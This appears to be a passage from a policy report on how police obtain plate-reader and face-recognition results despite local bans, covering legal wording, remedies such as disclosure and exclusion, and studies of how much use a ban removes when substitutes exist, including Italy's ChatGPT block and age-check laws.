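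A licence plate reader is a roadside camera that photographs every passing car. Software records the plate number, details such as the car's colour or a roof rack, and the time and place. Flock Safety, which runs the largest such network in the United States, keeps its customers' records in one database. Each customer chooses who else may search its records: nobody, particular agencies, every agency in the state or within a set distance, or agencies nationwide. One search can therefore cover the cameras of thousands of towns, and those of shops and neighbourhood groups that share their records with police.

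This pooling helps detectives follow a stolen car across county lines, but it also means that a state's limits on its own police may not protect the data they collect. Washington's Keep Washington Working law bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement, but Border Patrol still wants their data. Researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) asked local agencies for their Flock settings and search logs. UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) describes three ways immigration authorities benefited from the cameras.

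At least eight Washington agencies switched on direct sharing with Border Patrol (the "front door") at some point in 2025.

The "back door" let Border Patrol search the records of agencies that had not explicitly given it permission. At least ten police departments had such searches in their logs between May and August 2025. UWCHR could not establish how this happened. Flock admitted to an undisclosed pilot programme with Border Patrol's parent agency, but some departments may also have ticked a box for nationwide sharing without realising what it included. Across both routes, Border Patrol searched the data of 17 of the 22 agencies whose logs UWCHR lists.

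In a "side door" search, a local officer with legitimate access looks up a car on behalf of immigration agents. UWCHR found one clear case of a Washington agency doing this for ICE. On 23 May 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across the cameras of 89 customers and gave the reason as "ICE". Police in other states also ran thousands of immigration-related searches that covered Washington cameras. Many of those officers broke no law of their own state, but a Washington officer who ran the same search for ICE would probably have broken Washington law.

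Searches across state lines also served purposes other than immigration. In May 2025 a Texas officer looking for a woman who had given herself an abortion searched cameras nationwide, including some in Yakima and Prosser, Washington, where state law protects abortion as a fundamental right.

Sharing only within the state seems to have helped, though less reliably than UWCHR's text implies. UWCHR names three agencies with no documented back-door or side-door searches and says that all three appear to have shared only with Washington agencies. The police in Olympia and Mount Vernon fit that description, but UWCHR's appendix lists the third agency, the Kittitas County Sheriff's Office, as sharing with organisations outside Washington. The appendix shows no out-of-state organisations on the sharing lists of the Renton and Prosser police, yet Border Patrol searched both departments' data. An agency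 that checked its list could therefore have wrongly thought its data was protected.

### Searching the network without buying cameras

City councils usually control surveillance technology by deciding whether to pay for it, which gives them little control over a shared database that police can search for free. Using roughly four years of logs, the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting found at least eight agencies that searched Flock's network more than 110,000 times without a paid contract (Markovich, 2026, *Arizona law enforcement quietly tapped Flock's national database through no-cost deals*). Some agencies got access through other agencies, and others had free deals with Flock, which had approached some of them. The true number of searches is probably much higher, because the logs come from only a fraction of the agencies that use the network.

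Phoenix police ran more than 100,000 of these searches. In June 2021, their chief signed a free agreement with Flock that never went before the city council, and more than 200 officers used it. The city credits the searches with helping to solve murders and find missing people. The department let the agreement lapse in summer 2026, but Markovich reports that it kept searching for months afterwards. A city spokesperson said Flock had been slow to cut off access.

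Phoenix had no ban on plate readers, but these searches show how much borrowed use can grow when it takes no effort. The 100,000 searches over four years average about 25,000 a year. Austin's police, who had to email a colleague in Leander, received seven or eight known face search results a year. Phoenix is a bigger city and plate searches are more routine than face searches, but those differences are unlikely to explain a more than 3,000-fold gap.

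At least 11 Arizona agencies have cancelled their Flock contracts. Tempe is removing its cameras because "the risk of misuse is too great", its mayor told Fortune (2026). Removing them keeps Tempe's new data out of the network, but a police force with a free deal like the one in Phoenix could still search everyone else's cameras. A department that leaves Flock can also turn to a competitor. *Arizona police cancel Flock contracts over data misuse* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that Flock's rival Axon was marketing plate readers with built-in privacy protections as Arizona departments dropped Flock in August 2026.

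### Have blocks and audits reduced forbidden searches?

Flock responded to the 2025 revelations by putting federal agencies in a separate category and removing them from statewide and nationwide searches. It also lets customers block outside searches whose stated reason is "immigration" or "reproductive care", according to the Phoenix television station ABC15. Removing federal agencies should close much of the back door if Flock does it properly. Blocking searches by stated reason is a weak defence against side-door searches, because the officer seeking the data enters the reason.

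No published count compares forbidden searches before and after these changes, and a simple count could mislead. Suppose officers run 100 searches a month for ICE and give "immigration" as the reason for 80 of them. If a block leads them to type "investigation" for those 80 instead, the logged number of immigration searches drops from 80 to zero. Officers would still be running all 100 searches, but the block would have hidden them from auditors.

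Vague reasons are already common. Larson Newspapers, an Arizona publisher, reported that 53.8% of the 3,259,997 searches in one set of logs had no case number. The Arizona Daily Sun found officers who gave "Other Other" as their reason. A missing case number leaves an auditor with little to check, though it doesn't make the search improper.

Audits have been more useful against individual officers. The Tucson station KGUN 9 reported that a Milwaukee officer faces a criminal charge over 179 plate searches that prosecutors say he made for personal reasons. He has pleaded not guilty. Evidence that state rules have changed how whole agencies behave is harder to find. California forbids sharing plate data across state lines, Illinois requires outside agencies to promise in writing not to use its data for abortion or immigration enforcement, and Virginia limits searches to certain criminal investigations.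 UWCHR cites research suggesting that police regularly break all three laws. Arizona's attorney general opened an investigation into Flock and similar systems in 2026.

### Buying the data instead

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, sees the New Orleans arrangement as a possible "shell game" with constitutional protections, and compares it to police buying dossiers on suspects from data brokers. Buying phone location data works in much the same way. Many phone apps record where their users go, and the companies behind them pass the records to brokers, who combine and sell them. The records often carry an advertising number instead of a name, but a phone that is at the same address every night is easy to connect to a person.

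Police usually need a warrant to get similar records from a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records under a court order that required less evidence than a warrant does. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. The ACLU of Louisiana cites the ruling in arguing against tracking people across cameras in New Orleans.

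*Carpenter* concerned records that the government had forced a company to hand over. Agencies that buy data argue that the ruling doesn't cover voluntary sales, since a private customer could buy the same records. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in a 2021 memo to Congress. The argument is reasonable if the Fourth Amendment is mainly a limit on compulsion. But the Court in *Carpenter* was concerned with how much a long record of somebody's movements reveals, and a purchased record reveals just as much.

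Montana passed a law in 2025, Senate Bill 282, that bars its state and local agencies from buying sensitive data, including precise location, to get around the need for a warrant or similar court approval. The law does not bind federal agencies, but a bill in Congress, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have applied a similar rule to them. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Both measures are use restrictions, because brokers could still collect the data and sell it to private buyers.

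### How the uses came to light

UWCHR could count agencies and searches because Flock's system logs every query with the user, the time, the plate and the stated reason. Markovich used the same kind of log to find searches by agencies that had never bought a camera. The logs do not record what a search found, and they reveal a side-door search only if the officer gives the real reason. Researchers also have to obtain the logs, and five Washington cities refused to release those of outside searches, arguing that reports they had never reviewed were not public records. A sixth, Sedro-Woolley, said it had never run the reports and so had none to release.

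When an agency buys location data from a broker, the contract and invoice can show the payment but not whom the agency looked up.

In New Orleans, the alerts had been running for about two years when The Washington Post began asking for records. The later requests became public because Wollenweber could obtain emails from the police department. Officers also called and texted Project NOLA, sometimes from their personal phones, and those exchanges would not appear in the emails he obtained. Nobody has published the total number of alerts that city police received. Lagarde says he asks for a case number with every police request and plans a website showing how many requests he gets and from which agencies, but the public would have to trust his count.

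## Which legal wording and remedies close the gaps?

The bans in San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans all covered face matches as well as the software that produces them, yet police in all three cities received matches from outsiders. Tighter wording would close some of the gaps, especially the one for matches that police say they never requested. But wording matters less than the consequences for departments that break the rule, which have usually been minor. Disclosing records has achieved more than any other remedy.

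### How cities worded their bans

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) makes it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology on city-issued software or devices. The same ban covers "any information obtained from" the technology, but the code repeats the phrase about city-issued software and devices. Read literally, the clause on information might cover only results from the city's own software, in which case a match from a neighbouring police force's computer would be legal.

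That reading is probably wrong. The code has an exception for results that a department receives inadvertently, which would have little purpose if all outside results were already legal. Another subsection lets departments receive information from outsiders' surveillance technology except where the face recognition ban restricts it, which implies that the ban restricts some of it. The police have conceded that their borrowed searches broke the law. Still, the supervisors could remove the doubt by deleting "City-issued" from the clause on information, which would also make it clear that the ban covers matches an officer receives on a personal phone.

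The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024) also requires a department to get the board's approval before making any agreement, even an oral one, under which an outsider "regularly provides" it with data from surveillance technology. This rule might have covered an arrangement like Project NOLA's alerts, but someone would have had to prove that an agreement existed.

Pittsburgh's facial recognition ban does not affect databases and technology that "another government entity" operates, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). A Pittsburgh detective can therefore ask the state police for a face search without breaking the city's ban.

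The Markup examined 17 local bans and found six cities where officials acknowledged that police could still get results from outside. Boston, Madison and Alameda had wording similar to Pittsburgh's. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said they could use matches from other forces but not from businesses, while a Madison police spokesman said officers there could use matches from businesses. The count relied on officials' admissions, so the other 11 bans may have had the same gap. San Francisco was not among the six, although the same article described its gunfire case.

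In the sixth city, Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought her officers could use matches from agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the city's ban forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time. If he is right, the wording is useful because an officer who follows up an emailed match spends staff time, no matter who ran the search. But the police apply the law from day to day, so the chief's interpretation was likely to prevail unless somebody sued.

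Austin's exception for imminent danger is sensibly written, because the city manager, who is outside the police, decides, and the approval should leave a record. The exception doesn't seem to have caused Austin's problem, since the officers who went to Leander apparently ignored both the ban and the approval process.

Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. This removes many potential outside suppliers, and businesses lobbied against it. The Oregon Bankers Association asked for an exception so that banks could use facial recognition to give police evidence in robberies. A ban on police use alone would still allow this kind of supply. Portland's code also lets people sue a business for at least $1,000 for each day of a violation that harmed them. However, the city exempts anyone who must use the technology to comply with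 federal, state or local law, and it cannot bind businesses or police forces in other towns. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) describes bills in New York City that would limit face and voice scans at businesses and homes.

### Matches that police did not ask for

San Francisco's exception applies only if the department received the result inadvertently or unintentionally, did not request or solicit it, and logs it in its surveillance report. The bulletin about the gunfire suspect is a good test of these conditions. The police say they did not ask for a face search, but Mike Sena told The Markup that his intelligence centre runs one whenever it gets an identification request, so a bulletin can lead to a match even if the police don't request one.

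The first condition may therefore be more demanding than the second. The police could plausibly call the first match from the centre unintentional, but that would be harder to claim about the next one, once they had learned how the centre's analysts respond to bulletins.

Proving that an officer asked is difficult. A phone call leaves no written record, and both officers have a reason to describe the result as unsolicited. Emails don't always settle the question. MacMillan had the messages between Austin and Leander but still could not tell, for about half of the results, whether Austin's officers had asked for them. When a department sends a bulletin to every agency in the region, there may be no private request to find, because the bulletin serves as the request.

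The code is also unclear about what police may do with an unsolicited match. The exception covers "inadvertent or unintentional receipt, retention, access to, or use". Investigating someone because of a match is hardly accidental, so it seems to break the ban even if nobody asked for the match. A police spokesman told The Markup that the department "would not be able to use" such an identification in future. Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches* reports that Chesa Boudin, then the district attorney, took the same view of evidence gathered in violation of the ban. But a detective who has seen a name will still know it, even if the match can't be used. In the gunfire case, the police said that several officers had recognised the suspect before the match arrived, which may be true but is hard for an outsider to check.

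Techdirt suggests flagging bulletins from cities with bans so that analysts know not to run a face search. This would take almost no effort and would make the solicitation test easier to apply, because a department that left off the flag would have to explain why. But it might not stop Sena's analysts, because he is unwilling to hold back a possible match.

The logging condition has become weaker. In December 2024 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors changed the surveillance report from annual to every two years after the first report. This may explain why the police have published no facial recognition report for 2024, but not why they published none for 2023. The Board also dropped the requirement to report which outside bodies had received a department's data. However, departments must now give the date and location of each violation of a surveillance policy, whereas previously they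 could report violations in general terms.

### The silver platter doctrine

US federal courts once had a similar problem with evidence from illegal searches. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court barred federal prosecutors from using evidence that federal officers had seized unlawfully. The rule did not cover state police, so federal prosecutors could still use evidence that state officers had seized illegally and handed over, as long as no federal officer had taken part in the search. This became known as the silver platter doctrine, after Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in *Lustig v. United States* (1949) of state authorities handing over evidence "on a silver platter".

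The doctrine had its own version of the solicitation test. In *Gambino v. United States* (1927), the Court excluded evidence because state troopers had made the search solely on behalf of the federal government. Later courts had to determine how far federal officers had been involved in a search, much as a San Francisco judge would have to decide whether anyone asked for a match.

The Court abandoned the doctrine in *Elkins v. United States* (1960) by five votes to four. State police in Oregon had searched a home for obscene films and taken recording equipment instead. State courts found the search unlawful, but federal prosecutors used the equipment in a wiretapping case. The Court held that federal courts must exclude evidence from any state search that would have been unconstitutional if federal officers had carried it out. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the old doctrine invited federal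 officers to stay away from joint searches and tacitly encourage state officers to break the rules.

After *Elkins*, whether one agency had asked another to search no longer affected whether the evidence was admissible. A similar rule for face searches would exclude a match whenever the city's own police could not lawfully have run the search. Under that rule, Austin detectives would have gained little in court by getting matches through a contact in Leander.

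Cities cannot rely on *Elkins* itself, because it concerns violations of the Constitution and a borrowed face search may violate only a local rule. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), police arrested a man for an offence that, under state law, called only for a summons. They searched him and found cocaine, and the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the evidence. California's constitution goes further and, since a 1982 ballot measure, has barred the state's courts from excluding relevant evidence in criminal cases unless the federal Constitution requires exclusion or two-thirds of the legislature has approved an exception. The centre's matches therefore seem unlikely to lead to successful motions to suppress evidence, although Techdirt expected them to. Boudin's refusal to rely on the matches was a prosecutor's choice, and his successors could reverse it.

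State legislatures have more power here than cities do. Maine's 2021 law on government face surveillance makes data obtained in violation of the law inadmissible and requires officials to delete that data. But even a strong exclusion rule might not apply to data from a private supplier. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let the government use papers that private individuals had stolen, since no official had taken part in the theft.

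### GCHQ and American intercepts

A British case dealt directly with information received from a foreign agency. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had access to communications intercepted by the NSA. GCHQ generally needed a warrant to intercept such communications itself. Liberty, Privacy International and other campaign groups complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases against the intelligence services.

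In February 2015 the tribunal ruled that the arrangements for receiving the NSA's material had been unlawful because the public knew too little about the rules. It found that the arrangements had since become lawful because the government had disclosed a summary of the rules during the case. The groups therefore won a declaration and a public summary of the rules, but GCHQ could keep receiving the material.

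One of the disclosed rules is a good model for other restrictions. British agencies had to apply the same safeguards to foreign intercepts as to their own, whether or not they had requested the material. An agency therefore gains nothing by claiming the material was unsolicited. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted Britain's rules on receiving foreign intercepts, though it found Britain's own bulk interception had violated the right to privacy.

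### *People v. Zuhdi A.*

In June 2025 a New York City judge, Valentina Morales, dismissed a case that police had built on someone else's face search. FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York, v. Zuhdi A* reproduces her ruling. Police were looking for a man who had allegedly thrown an object at someone during a protest in April 2024, and their own face search had failed. Department policy allowed them to compare his picture only with arrest and parole photographs, unless a senior official approved a wider search.

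On 3 June a fire marshal ran the picture through the fire department's Clearview account and emailed a detective photographs of a high school graduate. About two hours later the detective had a name. The marshal then sent the detective the man's driver's licence photo, which the police would have needed a court's permission to obtain. The police changed the length of the man's neck in the photo and put it in a photo lineup, and the complainant picked him out.

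Prosecutors gave conflicting accounts of whether the marshal got involved after seeing a public wanted notice or an internal police alert. His first email began "Hey brother" and mentioned an earlier conversation, but nobody established who had called whom. Morales thought the emails suggested that the police might have asked for the marshal's help. Amsterdam News reported as fact that the marshal acted at a detective's request, which goes further than the ruling.

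Morales held that the marshal had acted in a law enforcement capacity. Fire marshals in New York have the powers of police officers, and he had used his official account and the department's software. His records therefore counted as in the prosecutors' possession, and the prosecutors had a duty to disclose them to the defence. The prosecutors had sent subpoenas to the fire department but never tried to enforce them, and five months after the second subpoena they had received seven pages.

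The four disclosure failures concerned the fire department's records, the altered photo, police disciplinary records and the complainant's medical records. Morales considered each one enough to invalidate the certificate that prosecutors must file before they can be ready for trial. She counted 187 days of delay, over the 183-day limit in the state's speedy-trial law, and dismissed the case.

The judge did not rule that the face search was illegal or exclude the match. She wrote that the investigation clearly broke police policy, but that was not why she dismissed the case. If prosecutors had disclosed everything promptly, they could have gone to trial with an identification that came from the same search. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represented the defendant, Zuhdi Ahmed, said the ruling made clear that the fire department had helped police sidestep the POST Act, the city's surveillance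 disclosure law. The ruling never mentions that law. It is unclear whether prosecutors appealed, since neither Legal Aid's statements that summer nor Amsterdam News's September report mentions an appeal.

This reasoning probably wouldn't cover a private supplier. Morales contrasted the marshal's work with a tip from an anonymous source or a private citizen, and Project NOLA's founder could argue that he is a private citizen who sends tips.

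### Output used in the European Union

Under Article 2(1)(c), the EU's AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when the output of their system "is used in the Union". According to Recital 22, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, a company in the EU could otherwise avoid the Act by sending data to a contractor abroad, which would run the AI system there and send back the results. Without this provision, the Act would not apply, because nobody would have sold or used the system in the EU.

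Suppose an employer in France sends recorded job interviews to an American agency that scores the applicants' emotions. The agency is a deployer whose output is used in the EU, so the ban on reading emotions at work should apply to it. But French regulators might struggle to collect a fine from an agency with no office in Europe. They might also struggle to punish the employer, because the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system "under its authority", and the employer only receives scores. The recital is slightly narrower than the article, since it refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. An agency that did not know where its client was might try to rely on that difference.

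Several exceptions leave room for police to get results from others:

- The ban on live face recognition has exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law that permits such uses, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each one beforehand.
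- Police may search recorded footage afterwards, which the Act treats as a high-risk use instead of a prohibited one. The definition of live recognition includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.
- Under Article 2(4), the Act does not apply to foreign public authorities that work with European police under a cooperation agreement, provided that they offer adequate safeguards for people's rights.
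- The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, whoever runs them.

The third exception matters most for borrowed searches. If the FBI runs a face search and sends the match to a European force under such an agreement, the Act does not bind the FBI. European police could therefore get results from a foreign agency, much as San Francisco's police got them from the regional intelligence centre. Data protection law would still limit how the European police could use those results.

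The Act has a narrower gap for private suppliers. Its definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the police, so a force cannot avoid the ban by hiring a contractor. But a shop owner who scanned passers-by on his own initiative and sent tips to the police could argue he was not acting on their behalf. He would still have to comply with data protection law, which restricts most private face recognition in Europe.

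Companies that violate the Act's prohibitions face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a police force that breaks the ban on live face recognition may face no fine.

### Which remedies have worked?

Disclosure has the best record. Ahmed's lawyers noticed the fire department's role in the first documents they received, and without that discovery the search might never have come to light. Records requests also exposed most of the known outside searches in Austin and New Orleans. But disclosure can be slow. Legal Aid asked the fire department for its facial recognition records in November 2024, got nothing, and sued in July 2025. Pinto (2026) reports in *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records* that New York's police commissioner might be held in contempt of court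 after years of litigation over police surveillance records.

Private lawsuits come second. They have changed practice mostly where someone suffered an obvious harm or the defendant was the supplier. In 2024 Detroit settled with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search, and agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone. In 2022 Clearview, a supplier of facial recognition, settled an ACLU suit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide, and to any Illinois police force for five years.

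A Florida man is suing over his arrest, one of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. In Kentucky, a federal judge denied immunity to a detective who had arrested an innocent man solely because of a face match, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026). The ruling lets the man's case continue but does not decide it. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that an appeals court threw out a nationwide settlement with Clearview that offered "meager" benefits, because no representative of the nationwide class had agreed to it beforehand.

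A suit over a breach of a local ban is harder to win, particularly in San Francisco. A plaintiff there can ask for a court order or a declaration but not for damages, and has no case if the city corrects the violation within 30 days of a written notice. The code does not specify how a department corrects a search that has already happened. Perhaps the department could delete the match, remind officers of the ban and post a notice online. If that counts as a correction, the police can break the ban repeatedly and correct each violation only after somebody complains. People whose faces the police searched also rarely find out, so they are unlikely to send a notice.

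Public reports have achieved less, though San Francisco's police did disclose four forbidden requests in one report. New York's POST Act requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. On 17 November 2026 the city's Department of Investigation found that the police largely complied with the Act but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for facial recognition, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. A department can publish a good policy, as the Act requires, while its detectives ignore it, so the finding is only partly reassuring. The Legal Aid Society (2025) alleges that a police intelligence unit produced face matches after the department's official search team had found none. The police revised their policy in February 2026 to comply with an amendment to the Act, according to the NYPD's *Facial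 Recognition* (2026).

Exclusion ranks fourth because none of the known borrowed searches in San Francisco, Austin, New Orleans or New York led a court to exclude a match. It could still be powerful, because it would take away what a detective hopes to gain. But prosecutors seldom offer a match as evidence, so excluding only the match would often change nothing, as in the Austin robbery case. An effective rule would also have to exclude evidence police found because of the match, but courts usually allow such evidence if police had another source for it or would have found it anyway.

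The main argument against exclusion is that it can free guilty people. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, wrote in 1926, "The criminal is to go free because the constable has blundered." One of Leander's matches led to a charge of aggravated assault. If the suspect was guilty, exclusion might have freed him because of a breach that did him little harm, and his victim would have suffered for it. Exclusion also does nothing for innocent people whose faces police search but who are never charged.

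Prosecutors would probably lose few cases if courts excluded evidence from forbidden face searches. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court cited an estimate that prosecutors lost between 0.6% and 2.35% of felony arrests because of illegal searches, though it warned that such percentages could still represent a large number of freed offenders. A rule limited to forbidden face searches would affect far fewer cases. Legislators could reduce the losses further by excluding evidence only when police broke the ban deliberately, but courts would again have to decide whether an officer had asked for the match.

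Discipline has achieved the least of the remedies. New York's policy allows administrative or criminal penalties for misuse of facial recognition, but no penalty is known in Ahmed's case. Morales twice ordered the prosecutors to find out whether the fire marshal had a disciplinary record, and their final filing did not show that they had asked. No discipline is known for the officers in San Francisco or New Orleans either.

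## How much use does a ban remove when a substitute is within reach?

The estimate that city bans prevented most police face searches rests on a rough comparison between Austin and Long Beach. Researchers have better data on three other restrictions: Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023, US state laws that make pornography sites check visitors' ages, and US state abortion bans. In each case, people in one place lost a supplier that people in similar places kept. Many of those who lost it switched when the substitute was free and online, but some went without when the substitute was a long drive away.

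None of the three is a pure use restriction. The Italian order bound OpenAI, the age-check laws bind websites, and abortion bans mostly punish the provider, not the patient. All three are still useful for studying displacement, because people could turn to suppliers that the rules did not reach.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its chatbot. OpenAI cut off users in Italy the next day and restored their access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns.

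*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studies more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Italians' output after the block with the change in Austria and France over the same days. On the first two working days, Italians became about 50% less likely to publish a release, a version of a program ready for others to download. There was no significant effect over the next three working days.

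The 50% figure applies only to users who listed an employer or other organisation, and on a typical day only 2.4% of them published a release. Broader measures of their output, such as the amount of code they submitted, did not change significantly.

Italians also looked for ways around the block. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a person's internet traffic through another place so that they appear to be there. On the first working day, Google searches for VPNs in Italy were 52 percentage points higher than expected, measured as a share of searches on the busiest day in the period. The rise faded over the next three days. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, was about 9% higher that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost two days finding a way around the block and then carried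 on as before. That is plausible, but they could not see whether the programmers who stopped publishing releases were the people searching for VPNs.

### Later studies of the Italian block

A year later the same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which dropped the earlier paper's main finding. The new paper covered more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison group, and found that the block had no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block. The suggested explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and beginners wasted time on errors they could not spot.

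Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and counted each user's projects, code changes and proposed changes. Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the block. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently and did not change significantly among more experienced users.

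The longer study period can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found a 7.9% fall in the first week alone. The two teams used different comparison countries and different cutoffs between beginners and experienced users, which may explain some of it. The average effect on output was probably small and negative, but it is unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

The effect also didn't fade as neatly as the 2023 paper suggested. The estimated falls in output in the four weeks of the block were 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%. Only the first is clearly different from zero, and the fourth is borderline. A second drop in the fourth week would suggest that not everyone had found a substitute by the third, but the weekly figures are too noisy to confirm that drop.

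The teams also disagree about which substitutes Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither had launched in Europe, and that no other general-purpose chatbot was publicly available. They seem to be right about Claude and Bard, but Italians did find other services. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, list the 25 fastest-rising Google searches connected with ChatGPT around the time of the block. Eleven mention VPNs, and another is "pizzagpt", an Italian site that gave access to OpenAI's model.

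Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs did not distort their results much, because the effect was similar in the first week, when they assume few people had installed one. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, and many VPNs take minutes to set up, so this check is weak.

A bigger problem is that GitHub activity measures what programmers produced, not how often they used ChatGPT. If output stayed the same, programmers may have got around the block, which would mean high displacement, or ChatGPT may not have mattered much to their work, in which case displacement could be zero.

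Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, came closer to measuring use. They checked financial analysts' reports with software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block. Those analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. So at least one group of professionals did not fully replace the AI use it had lost. Workplace rules may have been part of the reason. Many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, so an analyst who could easily get around the block at home might have had to break those rules to do so at work.

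### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is pornographic. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three in June 2025.

The two largest sites responded differently. Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana but blocked visitors from nearly every other state that passed a law, because those states required more intrusive checks. XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws. A Pornhub user in Texas could therefore switch to a similar free site without showing identification.

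Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured the response using synthetic control. This method combines data from places without a law into an artificial comparison state that closely tracks the real state's figures before the law took effect. The gap between the two afterwards is the law's estimated effect.

Over the three months after a law took effect, Google searches changed as follows, relative to the comparison:

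| Search term | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "porn" | +4.3% |

The study is stronger than most of its kind. Lang and colleagues published their hypotheses and code before running the main analysis, although they had already looked at Louisiana. The direction of the results held when they repeated the analysis with many other reasonable choices of method. In Texas, where a court put the state's law on hold, searches for Pornhub dropped only when the law took effect and the site left the state. This suggests that people were responding to the loss of the site and not to news about the law. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, gives the same figures for Pornhub, XVideos and VPNs.

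### What searches leave out

Searches are only a proxy for use, because people can visit a site without searching for it or search for it without visiting. Searches for Pornhub and XVideos rise and fall with visits to them, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. But that relationship may not hold when a site blocks visitors. Pornhub blocked whole states, so ordinary visits from those states should have fallen almost to zero, yet searches for it fell by only half. Some of the remaining searches probably came from people who didn't yet know the site was blocked.

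VPNs distort the figures too. A Texan who connects through a VPN in California may show up in Google's data as a Californian, so some of the apparent fall in Texas could be people who kept searching for Pornhub through a VPN. A search for "VPN" also does not show that the person searching installed one.

Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, followed searches for longer. VPN searches rose by about 47% in the week that Pornhub blocked a state, and stayed higher for about 20 weeks. People may have kept using VPNs after the searches declined, since someone who has installed one has no reason to keep searching for it. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and showed no sign of fading. Ford, an economist at a think tank, opposes the laws, but his results are broadly in line with those of Lang and colleagues.

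None of these figures separates children from adults, although the laws exist to protect children. Ford thinks the laws may work worst on teenagers, many of whom already use VPNs to get past school filters. That worry is reasonable for a determined 16-year-old, but it applies less to a ten-year-old who follows a link to Pornhub by accident and finds it blocked. The laws could therefore reduce harm to younger children even if total use hardly changed, but search data cannot show whether they do.

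### The age-check figures in the formula

The fall in total use equals coverage × compliance × (1 − displacement). If Pornhub and XVideos were the whole market and searches tracked visits exactly, compliance, the share of the covered site's use that stops, would be 0.51. Displacement would depend on the size of XVideos relative to Pornhub, because a 48% rise at a small site replaces fewer visits than the same rise at a large one. The search data do not show the sites' relative size, because Google scales each term to its own peak.

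| Size of XVideos relative to Pornhub (assumed) | Coverage | Compliance (measured) | Displacement | Fall in total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 18% |
| Three-quarters | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 9% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 1.5% |

If XVideos were more than about 6% larger than Pornhub, displacement would exceed 1 and total use would rise. Lang and colleagues think overall use probably fell, which fits all three rows of the table. But the calculation leaves out people who reached Pornhub through a VPN or moved to a third site. Including them would increase displacement, so total use probably fell by less than the table shows. Even in the top row, a single competitor gains nearly half of the use that Pornhub loses.

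### Abortion bans and travel distance

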